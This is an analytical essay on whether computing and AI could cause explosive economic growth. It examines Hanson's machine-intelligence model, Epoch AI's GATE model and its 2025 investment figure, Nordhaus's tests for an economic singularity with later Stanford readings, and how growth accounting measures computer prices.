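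An average person adds about $13,000 a year to world product. Crediting half of that to the brain and taking a tenth of the result values a computer that performs 10^18 calculations a second (one estimate of the brain's speed) at very roughly $1,000 a year. If such a computer costs $1,000 in 20 years and the world spends $1 trillion on them, they will add $1 trillion a year to output. If the price falls to $1 ten years later, the same spending will add $1,000 trillion a year, about ten times what the world produces today. The reader concluded that growth would pass 20% a year within 30 years.

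The same assumption gives absurd results when it starts in 1960. The reader's dollar value can't apply to that year, because it would make every computer of the time practically worthless, yet firms and governments paid large sums for them. What buyers paid is a fairer starting value. Suppose that in 1960 the world spent $1 billion on computers, that they added $1 billion to output, and that spending has stayed the same since. Suppose also that the price of a calculation has halved every two years, which is slow for this period. By 1990, $1 billion would buy 33,000 times as much computing and add $33 trillion a year, nearly as much as the whole world economy produced that year. By 2020, computers alone would add more than 10,000 times the actual world product. Starting from $10 million instead of $1 billion would delay these results by only 13 years.

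The value of one more calculation falls along with its price, so holding that value fixed is a mistake. Buyers keep adding computing until the last calculation is worth about what it costs. When calculations were expensive, people saved them for the most valuable jobs, such as payrolls and weapons design. As the price fell, people added less valuable uses, such as animating the icons on a phone. The old uses are still worth as much as before, so the total benefit has grown.

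Another reader suggested this possibility in the same discussion. The first reader replied that human brains have worked at a constant speed for 200 years while output per person has risen, so calculations must have become more valuable. But human work gained value partly because people were scarce compared with the machines and materials they worked with. Computing, unlike brains, became millions of times more plentiful, so the value of an extra unit should have fallen.

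Giving calculations a roughly fixed value makes sense in one situation, when a computer can do a worker's whole job. Its calculations are then worth at least that worker's wage, however little they cost to perform. Hanson had already modelled this situation, and in his model even the wage doesn't stay fixed.

### Hanson's model

Hanson announced a first version of his model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). In the 2001 version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, ordinary computers complement workers, while intelligent machines substitute for them. For example, an accountant with a better spreadsheet produces and earns more, but a machine accountant competes with the human one.

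Investors decide when the second kind appears. A machine must earn enough each year to cover the interest on its price and the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. If interest is 5% and computer prices halve every two years, a machine must earn about 40% of its price each year. A $100,000 machine that does the work of someone paid $20,000 is a bad investment, because it would need to earn $40,000. Two years later the same machine costs $50,000, needs to earn $20,000, and breaks even. Investors buy none before then, and afterwards they buy as many as they can profitably use.

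Growth before the switch follows this formula:

growth rate = (t + α·n + γ·p) / (1 − β − γ)

Here t is the growth rate of general technology, n is population growth, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The shares α, β and γ measure how much output responds to labour, to ordinary capital and to computers. Hanson sets t at 1%, n at 1.5%, α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, and lets computer prices halve every two years, so p is about 35%. The numerator is then 2.07% and the denominator is 0.48, so growth is 4.3% a year.

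After the switch, machines do what labour used to do, so labour's share moves from α to γ, which rises from 0.02 to 0.27. Population growth no longer matters. Falling computer prices now reduce the cost of more than a quarter of production's inputs, instead of a fiftieth. The numerator rises to 10.4%, and the denominator drops to 0.23 because the extra output also pays for more machines. Growth jumps to 45% a year, which doubles world product every 18 months and is roughly the pace at which computing improves, 35% a year on the same scale.

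Wages then fall as fast as computer prices, because workers can't charge more than the machines that could replace them cost. Hanson notes that people could still grow richer if they owned a constant share of the machines. If customers insist on human service for some jobs, and labour keeps a share of 0.05, the doubling time lengthens from 18 to 27 months, which is still explosive growth.

Hanson also works out a more realistic version, in which computers take over one type of job after another rather than all at once. He ranks jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do the jobs below a dividing line and people do those above it, and the line moves up as computers get cheaper. The table shows the formula's results, using his values, for different positions of the line. It leaves out two terms in his equation that depend on how fast the line is moving.

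| Share of jobs that computers do | Growth of world product, % a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8 |
| 7% (Hanson's starting point) | 4.3 |
| 25% | 8.4 |
| 50% | 16 |
| 75% | 27 |
| 100% | 45 |

The stage in which computers do some types of job and people do the rest might be short. In one of Hanson's examples, computers go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in only four years. The example assumes that people's advantage over computers is only three times as large in the harder jobs as in the easier ones, and that output per person grows by 22% a year during that time.

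### What Hanson's model implies for 1960 to 2020

Hanson's paper doesn't compare the formula with the historical record. He chose values that give what he calls a familiar growth rate, so the 4.3% isn't a prediction. It is also higher than the actual average from 1960 to 2024, which was 3.4%.

The formula can be roughly tested against past growth, but even the direction of its prediction depends on how large a share of output computers had. Suppose that share was zero in the 1960s, when population grew by 2.0% a year, and 0.02 in the 2010s, when population grew by 1.2%. With Hanson's other values, growth should have risen from 3.1% to about 4.2%, but it fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. If the share had reached only 0.001 by the 2010s, growth should have fallen slightly, to 2.7%, because slower population growth outweighs the small contribution from computers.

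Hanson describes computers as mostly irrelevant to growth in this early phase. That holds if their share is 0.001, but with his own value of 0.02, they account for about 40% of technological progress. In the job-by-job version, he has another reason to expect little effect at first, because one of the terms missing from the table slows growth while computers are just starting to take over jobs. Calculating how much it slows growth requires knowing how large the human advantage is in each job, and nobody has recorded that for the period since 1960.

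The years before the switch also contain very little information about growth after it. Hanson raises all three shares by a fifth and lowers the growth of general technology to keep growth before the switch the same. The doubling time after the switch then drops from 18 months to less than six. Both versions fit the years before the switch equally well, so no amount of data from those years could distinguish between them.

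One variant of Hanson's model has strong implications for past growth. In it, technology improves with experience, so faster growth itself speeds up progress. If labour's share then drops from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. Such sensitivity is hard to reconcile with sixty years in which machines took over a good deal of work and growth didn't rise. This record suggests Hanson was right to keep to the version with steady technology, which he chose because he wanted conservative results.

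Hanson's date for the change came from the curves he fitted to long-run growth in 1998, not from this model. His median forecast was that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. He stressed the large uncertainty, and a median leaves an even chance of a later date, but the figures for 2025 and the forecasts for 2026 show no sign of the change.

### How GATE works

Hanson takes the fall in computer prices as given, while Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is meant to explain it. Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI. GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) is its computer model of the world economy, which anyone can run on the group's website.

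In this model, an imaginary planner controls the whole world economy and tries to maximise people's consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, research on better hardware and research on better software. Spending more on AI reduces consumption now but raises output later.

Investment then produces what Epoch AI calls effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. If a better algorithm does the same job with half the calculations, effective compute doubles even though nobody has bought a new chip. Better software improves every existing machine, while better hardware only improves new ones. Research on either follows the same kind of equation:

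rate of progress = θ · (efficiency)^(−φ) · (research spending)^λ

With Epoch AI's default values, λ is 0.14, so doubling research spending speeds up progress by only about 10%. The exponent φ makes further gains harder to find. Each doubling of hardware efficiency slows later hardware progress by 5%, and each doubling of software efficiency slows later software progress by about 20%. In the model, expanding chip production rapidly is very expensive, and 30% of hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

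Effective compute determines how many kinds of work AI can do. The planner uses some of it to train larger AI systems, which can perform more tasks, and some to run existing systems, which is like hiring more digital workers. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. That share stays the same until training reaches a threshold, then rises by about 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. AI can do every task once a system has been trained with about 10^36.5 calculations, compared with 5 × 10^25 for the largest system when the simulation begins. The endpoint is extremely uncertain, and users can set it anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41.

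In the last step of GATE, people, digital workers and ordinary capital produce output, and the planner reinvests some of it in AI. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of about 0.6. For example, a hospital with unlimited diagnoses but no more nurses can't treat unlimited patients. Such weak links limit the gains from automation in GATE until AI can do nearly everything. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti build a model around them.

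To see how strong the limit is, suppose digital workers are so plentiful that 30% of tasks cost nothing, and everyone who did those tasks moves to the other 70%. With GATE's default values, output is at most 1.8 times its level without automation, before firms add any ordinary capital. With 10% of tasks automated, it is at most 1.19 times that level. Going from 10% to 30% therefore raises output by about half. Output grows by an extra 23% a year if that takes two years, or an extra 2% a year if it takes twenty.

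### Results and reviews

*AI and explosive growth redux*, by two of GATE's developers (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), reports that in simulations with the default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year when about 50–70% of tasks are automated. Potlogea and Ho had expected weak links to hold growth back more than this.

They don't take the dates literally. The default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely; the World Bank forecasts 2.8%. They therefore tested three changes that should slow growth in the model. In the changed version, companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors aren't sure that full automation is possible, and workers who lose a task to AI can't move to another. With all three changes, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and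 becomes explosive around full automation.

Epoch AI also published two outside reviews. In one, the economist Ben Golub praised the model and recommended publication, but questioned whether people and AI will keep complementing each other in the same way. GATE represents this relationship with a single number that never changes, but AI that now does routine work for an experienced employee might later manage or replace that employee. Golub also wanted more discussion of new tasks, which could keep people employed after AI takes over the old ones. He thought such changes could alter the model's main predictions as well as its numbers.

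Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, thought GATE was too conservative. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he argues that it in effect ignores AI that works faster or better than any person. Such systems might speed up research far more than the equations allow, or find quicker ways to build chip factories. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the outcome he considered most typical. He spent about three hours on the paper, skimmed parts of it, and wasn't always sure whether the model left something out or handled it differently.

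Potlogea and Ho argue that criticism from both directions is a reason to take the results seriously. That argument is weak because a model can be wrong in several ways at once, and the errors may not cancel. Golub's and Greenblatt's objections are also mostly about the future, and neither reviewer lists GATE's lack of a test against past growth as a weakness.

### GATE and the years before 2025

GATE's simulations start in 2025, and the paper contains no run for 1960 to 2020. Epoch AI's list of work that the economics of AI still lacks includes comparisons of how existing models have performed in the past.

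GATE uses past data only to set its starting point. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing rose from nothing to 0.1% of world GDP by the 2000s, and calculates that its equations match that share if AI can do 10% of tasks. It also cites an estimate by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that automation changed the task content of production by about 10% between 1987 and 2017. Epoch AI chose the starting value of 10% to agree with these figures, so the figures don't test the model.

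The production side of GATE is simple enough to check by hand. If computers went from doing no tasks in 1960 to doing 10% of them in 2020, output would have risen by at most 19%, or about 31% after firms had added capital to match. That is 0.3–0.4% a year over sixty years. GATE can therefore explain why cheaper computing didn't produce explosive growth. Computers could do only a few tasks, and even an unlimited supply of those tasks would have added little to output without the rest.

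GATE is worse at explaining the growth that did happen. World output per person rose by about 1.9% a year over this period. GATE holds all technology outside AI constant, so a run from 1960 would leave out better engines, crops and medicines and would probably predict much too little growth. Epoch AI made this choice partly because letting AI improve technology in general can produce hyperbolic growth, which its method can't handle. It considers the omission conservative for forecasts of future growth.

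A full run would also test GATE's planner, which knows from the start how much computing full automation requires and what it will be worth. Starting in 1960, it might wait several decades until computing was cheap enough, or it might invest heavily in computers long before anyone did. Only a simulation could show which, and the result would be a useful check on how GATE handles present-day investment.

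### The $25 trillion investment

The part of GATE that can already be compared with events is the planner's spending. Potlogea and Ho report that the optimal investment in AI for 2025 in the model is $25 trillion, about 24% of world product. The figure is so high because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do all of that work, getting there even slightly sooner would be worth an enormous amount.

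Actual spending was far lower. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies invested about $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026. GATE's figure of $25 trillion is about 60 times what they spent in 2025 and 34 times what they planned for 2026. The comparison is rough because the four companies also invest in things unrelated to AI, such as warehouses, and other companies invest in AI too. But even three times the 2025 total would still be only a twentieth of GATE's figure.

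One reply is that GATE calculates what would be best for the world rather than forecasting what companies will do. A company can't stop competitors from learning from the better algorithms it discovers, so it invests less than a planner would. In its launch post, Epoch AI calls the model's immediate jump in AI spending unrealistic and advises against reading the results as precise predictions.

This reply is weakened by Golub's point that, apart from the spillovers from research, well-functioning markets would make the same choice as the planner. Epoch AI itself suggests that the planner's path may be a reasonable forecast if the main markets are competitive, though it warns that the spillovers could bias the path upwards. Anyone who uses this reply therefore has to name obstacles large enough to explain a sixtyfold gap. Potlogea and Ho found that allowing for research spillovers barely changed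 modelled investment in 2025. Adding uncertainty about whether full automation is possible cut it from 24% to about 15% of world product, still some 40 times what the four companies spent.

The GATE paper suggests other explanations for the gap between AI investment in its model and actual spending, including future regulation, taxes on AI profits, the cost of robots for physical work and caution. It also accepts that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Even so, it takes the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is at least as good a reason to doubt the model's estimate of the returns, since investors with a great deal of money at stake have chosen to spend so much less. Spending is rising quickly, so investors may later accept that estimate. But the rapid growth in the model's default run depends on AI taking over tasks within a few years,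 and the planner in the model pays for that with trillions of dollars that nobody invested in 2025.

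## Nordhaus's tests for an approaching acceleration

Nordhaus wanted a model that he could compare with existing data, whereas Hanson's model and GATE offer little to check against the years since 1960. In his 2015 working paper, he asked what American statistics would show in the decades before computers pushed growth above 20% a year, which he called an economic singularity. He derived seven tests and concluded that the singularity is not near. He revised the paper in 2017, and the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published it in 2021 with a different list of tests.

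### The supply-side model

In this model, firms produce output from labour and information capital. Everything else, from land to lorries, counts as part of labour, so information capital is the only input that improves. The economy invests a fixed share of its output in more of it. Output then grows as follows:

growth rate = β·(h + s·Y/K − d) + (1 − β)·n

Y is output, K is the amount of information capital, and h is the rate at which that capital improves. Each year, the economy invests a share s of output, and a share d of the capital wears out. The first bracket is therefore the growth of capital in both quality and quantity. Labour grows at rate n, and β measures how much output responds to capital. If β is 0.3, 1% more capital adds 0.3% to output. In competitive markets, β equals the capital share.

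How β changes depends on the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour. If the elasticity is exactly one, β stays constant and growth settles at n + h·β/(1 − β). With a constant workforce (n = 0), a β of 0.3 and capital that improves by 10% a year (h = 0.10), growth is 4.3% a year.

If the elasticity is below one, firms run out of uses for extra computing faster than it gets cheaper. The capital share shrinks towards zero, and output eventually grows no faster than the workforce, even if computers keep improving as fast as before.

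If the elasticity is above one, the capital share rises towards 100%. Computers then produce nearly all output, some of which is invested in more and better computers, and no scarce input slows growth. Output per unit of capital, Y/K, grows at rate h, so the investment term in the equation also grows by 10% a year, doubling every seven years. The growth rate therefore rises without limit, even though the pace of innovation is constant.

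Nordhaus found this so surprising that he ran a simulation to check it. He assumed a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth passes 20% a year when the capital share reaches about 80%, and it exceeds 200% a year, the top of his chart, after about 70 years.

It takes so long because, with an elasticity of 1.25, only a little above one, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income rises only a fifth as fast as effective capital per worker. Effective capital grows by about 14% a year at first, so the ratio rises by about 3% a year. If capital starts with 30% of income, its share would take nearly 80 years to reach 80% at that pace. It gets there somewhat sooner because the growth of effective capital speeds up.

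Wages also grow rapidly, by 200% a year in year 80. In Hanson's model, wages fall because machines replace workers completely. In this model, computers replace workers readily but never perfectly, so workers' share of output shrinks toward zero, but output is enormous and still growing.

### What consumers buy

Growth could also rise if spending moved towards the goods that improve fastest. Nordhaus looks for signs of this shift, which he calls "Baumol's cost euphoria". The economist William Baumol drew attention to the opposite problem, often called cost disease, in which industries that hardly improve, such as the performing arts, take a growing share of spending and slow the whole economy down.

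Nordhaus imagines two goods, information and handicrafts. If information gets cheaper by 10% a year relative to handicrafts and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1.25, spending on information rises by 2.5% a year relative to spending on handicrafts. Computers made up about 2.0% of spending in 2000, and these values would raise that to 2.6% after a decade, which he says is almost exactly what happened. But the shift would add only 0.06 percentage points to consumption growth over those ten years.

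Even if people spent all their money on information, this mechanism could make consumption grow only as fast as the production of information improved. Nordhaus still treated this as a possible singularity in the 2015 version, but in his 2017 revision he wrote that only the supply side can produce one.

Nordhaus tested the demand side by checking whether categories of consumption that became relatively cheaper gained or lost share. He used US data on up to 90 categories from 1929 to 2012. Over the whole period, a category whose relative price fell by 10% lost about 4.4% of its share, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.56. The test therefore does not indicate an approaching acceleration.

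That result depends heavily on data from the decades before home computers. For 1990–2013 alone, the estimate implies an elasticity of about 1.2, although it isn't statistically distinguishable from one. Nordhaus also examined data on six information-technology categories for 1990 to 2012. Relative prices fell in all of them, but only three gained share.

Changes in spending shares have a small effect on growth in any case. In a dozen categories with reliable price data, they reduced consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Most of that came from petrol, which people keep buying when its price rises. Without petrol, the reduction was 0.015 points.

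### The six supply-side tests

If the economy were approaching a singularity, productivity growth should be rising. Nordhaus finds that TFP in American private business grew by an average of 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, and that the rate drifted slightly downwards. Growth was no faster after 1990 than before. In the longer series in Nordhaus's 2017 revision, which starts in 1890, growth peaks in the 1950s and is 1.0% a year for 2000–14. This test is clearly negative, though a positive result would have been weak evidence because many things besides computers can raise productivity.

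A rising capital share is a more specific sign. Nordhaus estimates that the American share rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000. At that rate it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. He counts the test as positive but doesn't claim to know why the share rose. His measure includes all income that isn't pay for employees, such as depreciation, mineral royalties and the earnings of business owners. Other economists attribute much of the rise in the capital share to housing or measurement errors.

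The price of capital goods should fall ever faster as cheap computing spreads through the capital stock, but the decline slowed after 2000. Relative to wages, the price of all private capital fell by 1.4% a year from 1960 to 1990, 1.5% in the 1990s and only 0.5% from 2000 to 2012.

If an acceleration is approaching, the ratio of quality-adjusted capital to output should rise quickly. The overall ratio fell in all three of those periods, by between 0.2% and 1.2% a year. Information-processing equipment grew faster than output, but the gap narrowed from 6.4% a year in 1960–90 to 3.9% in 2000–12. For software, the gap narrowed from 18.2% to 3.2%.

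This failure also weakens the positive result for the capital share. With an elasticity of 1.25, the capital share in the model is proportional to the fifth root of the capital-output ratio, so the ratio would have to nearly double for the share to rise from 35% to 40%. Any other elasticity above one would also require the ratio to rise. But the ratio fell slightly after 2000 while the capital share rose. Unless the official figures badly understate how much capital improved, something other than Nordhaus's mechanism raised the share.

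Information capital should also become a larger share of capital, eventually approaching 100%. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property together made up 4.6% of private capital in 1960, 9.1% in 1990 and 10.1% in 2012. Nordhaus counts this rise as a positive result, but calculates that the share would take more than a century to reach 80%. These figures overstate the share of information capital, because intellectual property includes pharmaceutical research and films. Computers and software alone were 2.1% of private capital in 2012, and the share of computers had fallen since 1990.

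Wage growth should accelerate along with output. Real pay, including benefits, grew by 1.8% a year from 1960 to 1990, by 2.0% in the 1990s and by 1.1% from 2000 to 2013. The test is negative, but the prediction assumes that all workers are alike. Nordhaus also considers a case in which machines can fully replace unskilled workers but not skilled ones. Unskilled wages then fall with the price of machines while skilled wages rise sharply, so neither change might be visible in average pay. He compares the unskilled workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once and were replaced by calculating machines.

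Five of the seven tests are negative, counting the one on consumer spending. The two positive tests imply that growth of 20% a year is about a century or more away. Measurement errors affect these two least, because both compare sums of money and don't depend on estimates of how much products have improved. The negative results for productivity and wages do depend on such estimates.

### The elasticity itself

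Nordhaus's 2017 revision drops the tests of capital prices and wages, no longer counts the one on consumer spending, and adds two others. The first tests whether official statistics are missing a surge in productivity. Nordhaus concludes that they aren't, because productivity growth didn't pick up broadly in the industries that use information technology. The second directly tests whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one.

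The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is the most important number in the model, and nobody has measured it well. The published estimates Nordhaus reviews range from about 0.7 for American manufacturing to about 1.25. His own estimate for 1948–2014 is 1.08 if technology improves labour and capital equally, but 0.66 if he allows it to improve one steadily faster than the other. He writes that "the data speak softly if at all" and marks the result as ambiguous.

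He also calculated elasticities for particular kinds of information capital by comparing the change in each kind's share of the capital stock with the change in its relative price.

| Calculated elasticity | 1965–89 | 1989–2000 | 2000–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment | 1.70 | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| Computers | 1.33 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Communications equipment | 2.05 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
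| Software | 2.65 | 3.64 | 1.25 |

These figures count against the model, at least for hardware. Until 2000, firms responded to cheaper computers by spending a larger share of their capital on them. After 2000, that share fell even though prices kept falling. The evidence is indirect, however, because it shows how readily firms swap computers for other kinds of capital, whereas the model depends on how readily they swap computers for workers. The calculation also attributes every change in the share to price, including changes caused by the end of the dot-com boom.

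With the new list, four of the six tests are negative or ambiguous and two are weakly positive. In the published version of 2021, Nordhaus again tentatively concludes that the singularity is not near, and says that the tests can give early warning of one.

### Readings for 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates some of the tests every month. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve US data series and, as of July 2026, finds no decisive evidence of a transformation. The table compares the lab's readings with Nordhaus's results.

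| Test | Nordhaus, 2015 | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending shares | Negative | Not counted | Not included |
| Productivity growth | Negative | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital share | Positive | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital goods prices | Negative | Not included | Not included |
| Capital-output ratio | Negative | Negative | Not included |
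| Information capital's share | Positive | Positive | Mild to strong evidence |
| Wage growth | Negative | Not included | Not included |
| Elasticity above one | Not included | Ambiguous | Not included |
| Unmeasured productivity growth | Not counted | Negative | Not included |

The test results have hardly changed since 2015. The two tests that were positive then still are, and productivity growth has not departed from recent levels.

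The lab fits a trend to each series, usually for 1997–2019, and simulates what would have happened if the series had stayed around its 2010 level. It reports "strong evidence" when the average for the latest year is at or above the 95th percentile of those simulations. The lab chose this method so that lasting gains would count, but a series that was already rising before 2010 will eventually pass that mark if it simply keeps rising. This seems to have happened with the capital share and with the share of software and research in business capital, since the lab describes both as continuing their historical upward trends. The "strong evidence" label therefore doesn't mean that either series sped up when modern AI arrived.

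Information-processing equipment has regained the share of business equipment that it last had in the early 2000s. If its relative price was still falling as its share rose, the elasticity is back above one. But if firms were paying more for scarce chips, the same rise would point to an elasticity below one.

The lab left out the capital-output ratio because its researchers don't know which way it should move. They expect it to fall eventually, because each unit of capital would produce more and more once machines drive growth. Their disagreement with Nordhaus is partly about units. In his model, quality-adjusted capital rises relative to output and then levels off, while the number of machines per unit of output ends up falling. The ratio isn't much use as a warning because the direction of its change can depend on how well statisticians adjust for quality.

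The two sources also disagree about interest rates. Nordhaus writes that they fall to zero as growth accelerates, while the Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects them to rise because capital becomes more productive and people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Nordhaus's own equation supports the lab's prediction. Output per unit of capital keeps rising, and nearly all that output goes to the owners of capital, so their return must also rise. The lab finds real interest rates high enough to count as mild evidence of an approaching acceleration, but increased government borrowing can also raise rates.

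### How much warning the tests would give

All of this evidence comes from the United States. That is mostly an advantage for testing a model about computers replacing workers, since it keeps catch-up growth out of the figures. But American data can't test the population feedback in Roodman's model, and a boom in building computers or robots could raise output in another country first. The American trend in the capital share, at least, is not unusual. Research that Nordhaus cites found that labour's share of income fell by about five percentage points worldwide between 1975 and 2012.

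A more serious problem is that the model predicts almost no change in total growth for a very long time. Nordhaus counts all other capital as labour, so the share that matters is information capital's share of income. If this was 1% in 1960, his values of 10% for improvement and 1.25 for the elasticity imply that it would have risen to a little over 3% by 2020, adding about a quarter of a percentage point to growth. Much larger changes in population and oil prices would have hidden that increase completely. Flat growth since 1960 is therefore weak evidence against the model. The fall in computers' share of capital after 2000 is better evidence, because the model predicts a steady rise in that share.

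The tests also assume that substitution is equally easy at every stage. In Hanson's model the switch to intelligent machines is abrupt, or takes a few years in the gradual version, so the capital share would not give decades of warning. Nordhaus's tests are good at detecting a slow takeover by machines that are only slightly better than equal substitutes for labour, but poor at detecting a sudden one.

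The dates deserve even less confidence. Nordhaus calls projecting the capital share "clearly a primitive exercise", and small changes in method greatly affect the dates. He extends the capital share in a straight line, adding about half a point a year. If it instead grew by a constant percentage, starting from 40% in 2015 and rising at first by the same half-point, it would reach 80% in the 2070s. For information capital, he assumes constant percentage growth, which gives a date of about 2150 when applied to the combined figures for equipment and intellectual property. A straight line through the same figures would take more than 600 years.

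The 80% threshold also depends on the simulation's assumption that capital improves by 10% a year. If capital improved by 20% a year, the formula for steady growth would give 20% growth at a capital share of only 50%. But most of the income in the official capital share comes from buildings, vehicles and other assets that improve slowly. If these still made up most of the capital stock, owners of capital could receive 80% of income while growth stayed far below 20%. The capital share is a warning sign only if information capital is also coming to dominate the capital stock, and in 2012 computers and software were still only about 2% of it.

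Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* is blunter about the results, counting four of the six supply-side predictions as wrong about the direction of change. Hanson adds that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital below one, which would rule out the mechanism. That goes further than Nordhaus's later review, which leaves open whether the elasticity is above or below one. "Failed" fairly describes the claim that a singularity is visibly approaching, but it is too strong for the mechanism itself, which could be real and still too small to detect.

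Even so, Hanson thought the paper set a good standard for later work, because it turned a vague idea into predictions that data could contradict. He asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete model of a singularity that fits the data better.

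## How growth accounting measures computing

Nordhaus's tests rely on official figures for the amount and cost of computing the economy uses. If statisticians understate how much computers have improved, growth may have accelerated without anyone recording it. But even if the figures are accurate, a fast-improving input can contribute little to total growth.

### From income share to contribution

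Growth accounting credits each input with part of the growth in output, using one formula:

contribution to growth = share of income × growth of real quantity

If computers earn 2% of national income and the quantity of computing grows by 20% a year, computing adds 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 percentage points to annual economic growth.

Firms keep buying computers until the last one earns only what it costs, so computing's share of income indicates how much output a little more computing would add. If that share is 2%, 1% more computing raises output by about 0.02%.

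*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) contrasts steady growth with a hundred-million-fold gain in computing. The formula explains much of this contrast. If computing's share is constant at 2%, each doubling of computing multiplies output by 2^0.02, or 1.014. A hundred-million-fold gain is about 27 doublings, which raise output by 45%, or about 0.7% a year over 50 years. At a share of 0.5%, the same gain raises output by only 10%, or less than 0.2% a year.

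A wrong income share moves growth between computing and TFP without changing total growth. A wrong quantity is more serious because newly built computers are part of output as well as an input.

A firm that owns its computers pays no rent for them, so growth accountants estimate the share by working out what the computers must earn, as investors do in Hanson's model. At 5% interest, computers worth $100 that lose 35% of their value a year must earn $40, while an office building worth $100 that loses 2% needs to earn only $7. If computers are 2% of the capital stock and buildings are the rest, computers earn about 10% of all capital income. With a capital share of 40%, that is 4% of national income, twice their share of the capital stock.

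### Counting better machines

The real quantity of computing is spending divided by a price index. If firms spend 5% more on computers while computer prices fall by 15%, the quantity rises by about 24%. The result depends heavily on the price index because computers vary in quality and can't simply be counted like tonnes of wheat.

The simplest kind of price index, the matched-model index, tracks the price of the same machine over time. Suppose a laptop costs $1,000 in January, and in July the maker replaces it with one that costs the same and runs twice as fast. The index records a fall in price only if the maker cut the old model's price before withdrawing it. Otherwise, it switches to the new model and omits the improvement.

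Hedonic methods estimate what buyers pay for each feature. A statistician collects prices and specifications for many machines and fits an equation such as:

ln(price) = a_t + b₁·ln(speed) + b₂·ln(memory)

The constants b₁ and b₂ measure how much the price rises with speed and memory. The term a_t is the price level in year t for a machine with given features, so its change from year to year is the quality-adjusted price change. If buyers pay 20% more for twice the speed, the new laptop is equivalent to the old one priced at $833, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by about 17%.

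A hedonic price index depends on which features the statistician includes. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, describe an example from processor chips. An index that controlled for chips' scores on benchmark tasks fell more than 20 percentage points a year faster in 2000–13 than one that controlled for technical features such as clock speed. Chip designers had found ways to improve performance that the technical features didn't capture.

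### Official prices and the cost of a calculation

Nordhaus writes that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2012, but the figure makes sense instead as growth in the amount of computing that a dollar buys. At that rate, the amount rises about 2 × 10^13-fold in 72 years, and the cost of a computation falls by about 35% a year. A 53% annual fall would have cut the cost by a factor of about 4 × 10^23, but the scale of his chart, which goes back to 1850, covers a factor of only 10^16.

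Official price indexes for computers have fallen much more slowly. The table shows American figures that Byrne and colleagues compiled, alongside their alternative indexes, which draw on outside research. Their "liberal" index for all information technology (IT) adds assumptions about software and specialised equipment, which researchers have studied less.

| Average price change, % a year | 1947–78 | 1978–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 |
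|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals, official | −18.1 (from 1958) | −14.6 | −19.3 | −6.6 |
| Computers and peripherals, alternative | −18.1 (from 1958) | −19.0 | −27.3 | −18.6 |
| All IT investment, official | 0.2 | −2.2 | −6.1 | −1.4 |
| All IT investment, liberal alternative | −3.9 | −6.5 | −11.2 | −5.9 |

Much of the gap between Nordhaus's figure and the official ones reflects real differences in what they measure. He measures cost relative to the general price level, which rose by a few per cent a year over the period, while the official indexes measure prices in current dollars. He also measures the price of a calculation, whereas firms buy whole machines. The processor makes up only about 15% of a PC's value. The screen, casing and assembly got cheaper much more slowly, and few buyers would pay twice as much for twice the speed.

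But part of the gap comes from errors in the official indexes. After 2010, the official price index for PCs moved almost exactly in line with their average price, which would mean that PCs had stopped improving. Byrne and colleagues trace this partly to imports. The index for imported computers fell 14 points a year more slowly than the one for American-made computers, yet the imported share of purchases rose from 50% to 90%. Buyers are unlikely to have switched on that scale if imports had really been getting more expensive relative to American machines. More than 60% of the import index by value came from prices that companies charge their own subsidiaries, which may not follow market prices. The accounts also calculated the two indexes separately, so they missed any saving a firm made by switching from an American machine to a cheaper imported one.

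The official producer price index for data storage seems to have a similar error. It fell by 12% a year from 1993 to 2014, while the price per gigabyte of hard disks fell by 35% a year. Most of the gap looks like an error, because an index based on prices for individual models fell nearly as fast as the price per gigabyte.

Even using Nordhaus's full 35% annual price decline for computer hardware, instead of 15%, would raise measured growth only modestly. If hardware has a 1% share of income, its contribution to annual growth rises by about 0.2 percentage points.

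### Which year's prices to use

Adding computing to other goods requires a price for each, and relative prices have changed enormously since 1960. In a hypothetical economy, people spend $1 on computing and $99 on everything else in 1960. By 2020, the economy produces three times as much of everything else, at the same price. Computing costs a millionth of what it did, but people buy three million times as much, so they spend $3 on it. Computing's share of spending is 1% in both years.

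| Prices used | Output in 1960 | Output in 2020 | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1960 prices | $100 | $3,000,297 | 18.7 |
| Fixed 2020 prices | $99 | $300 | 1.9 |
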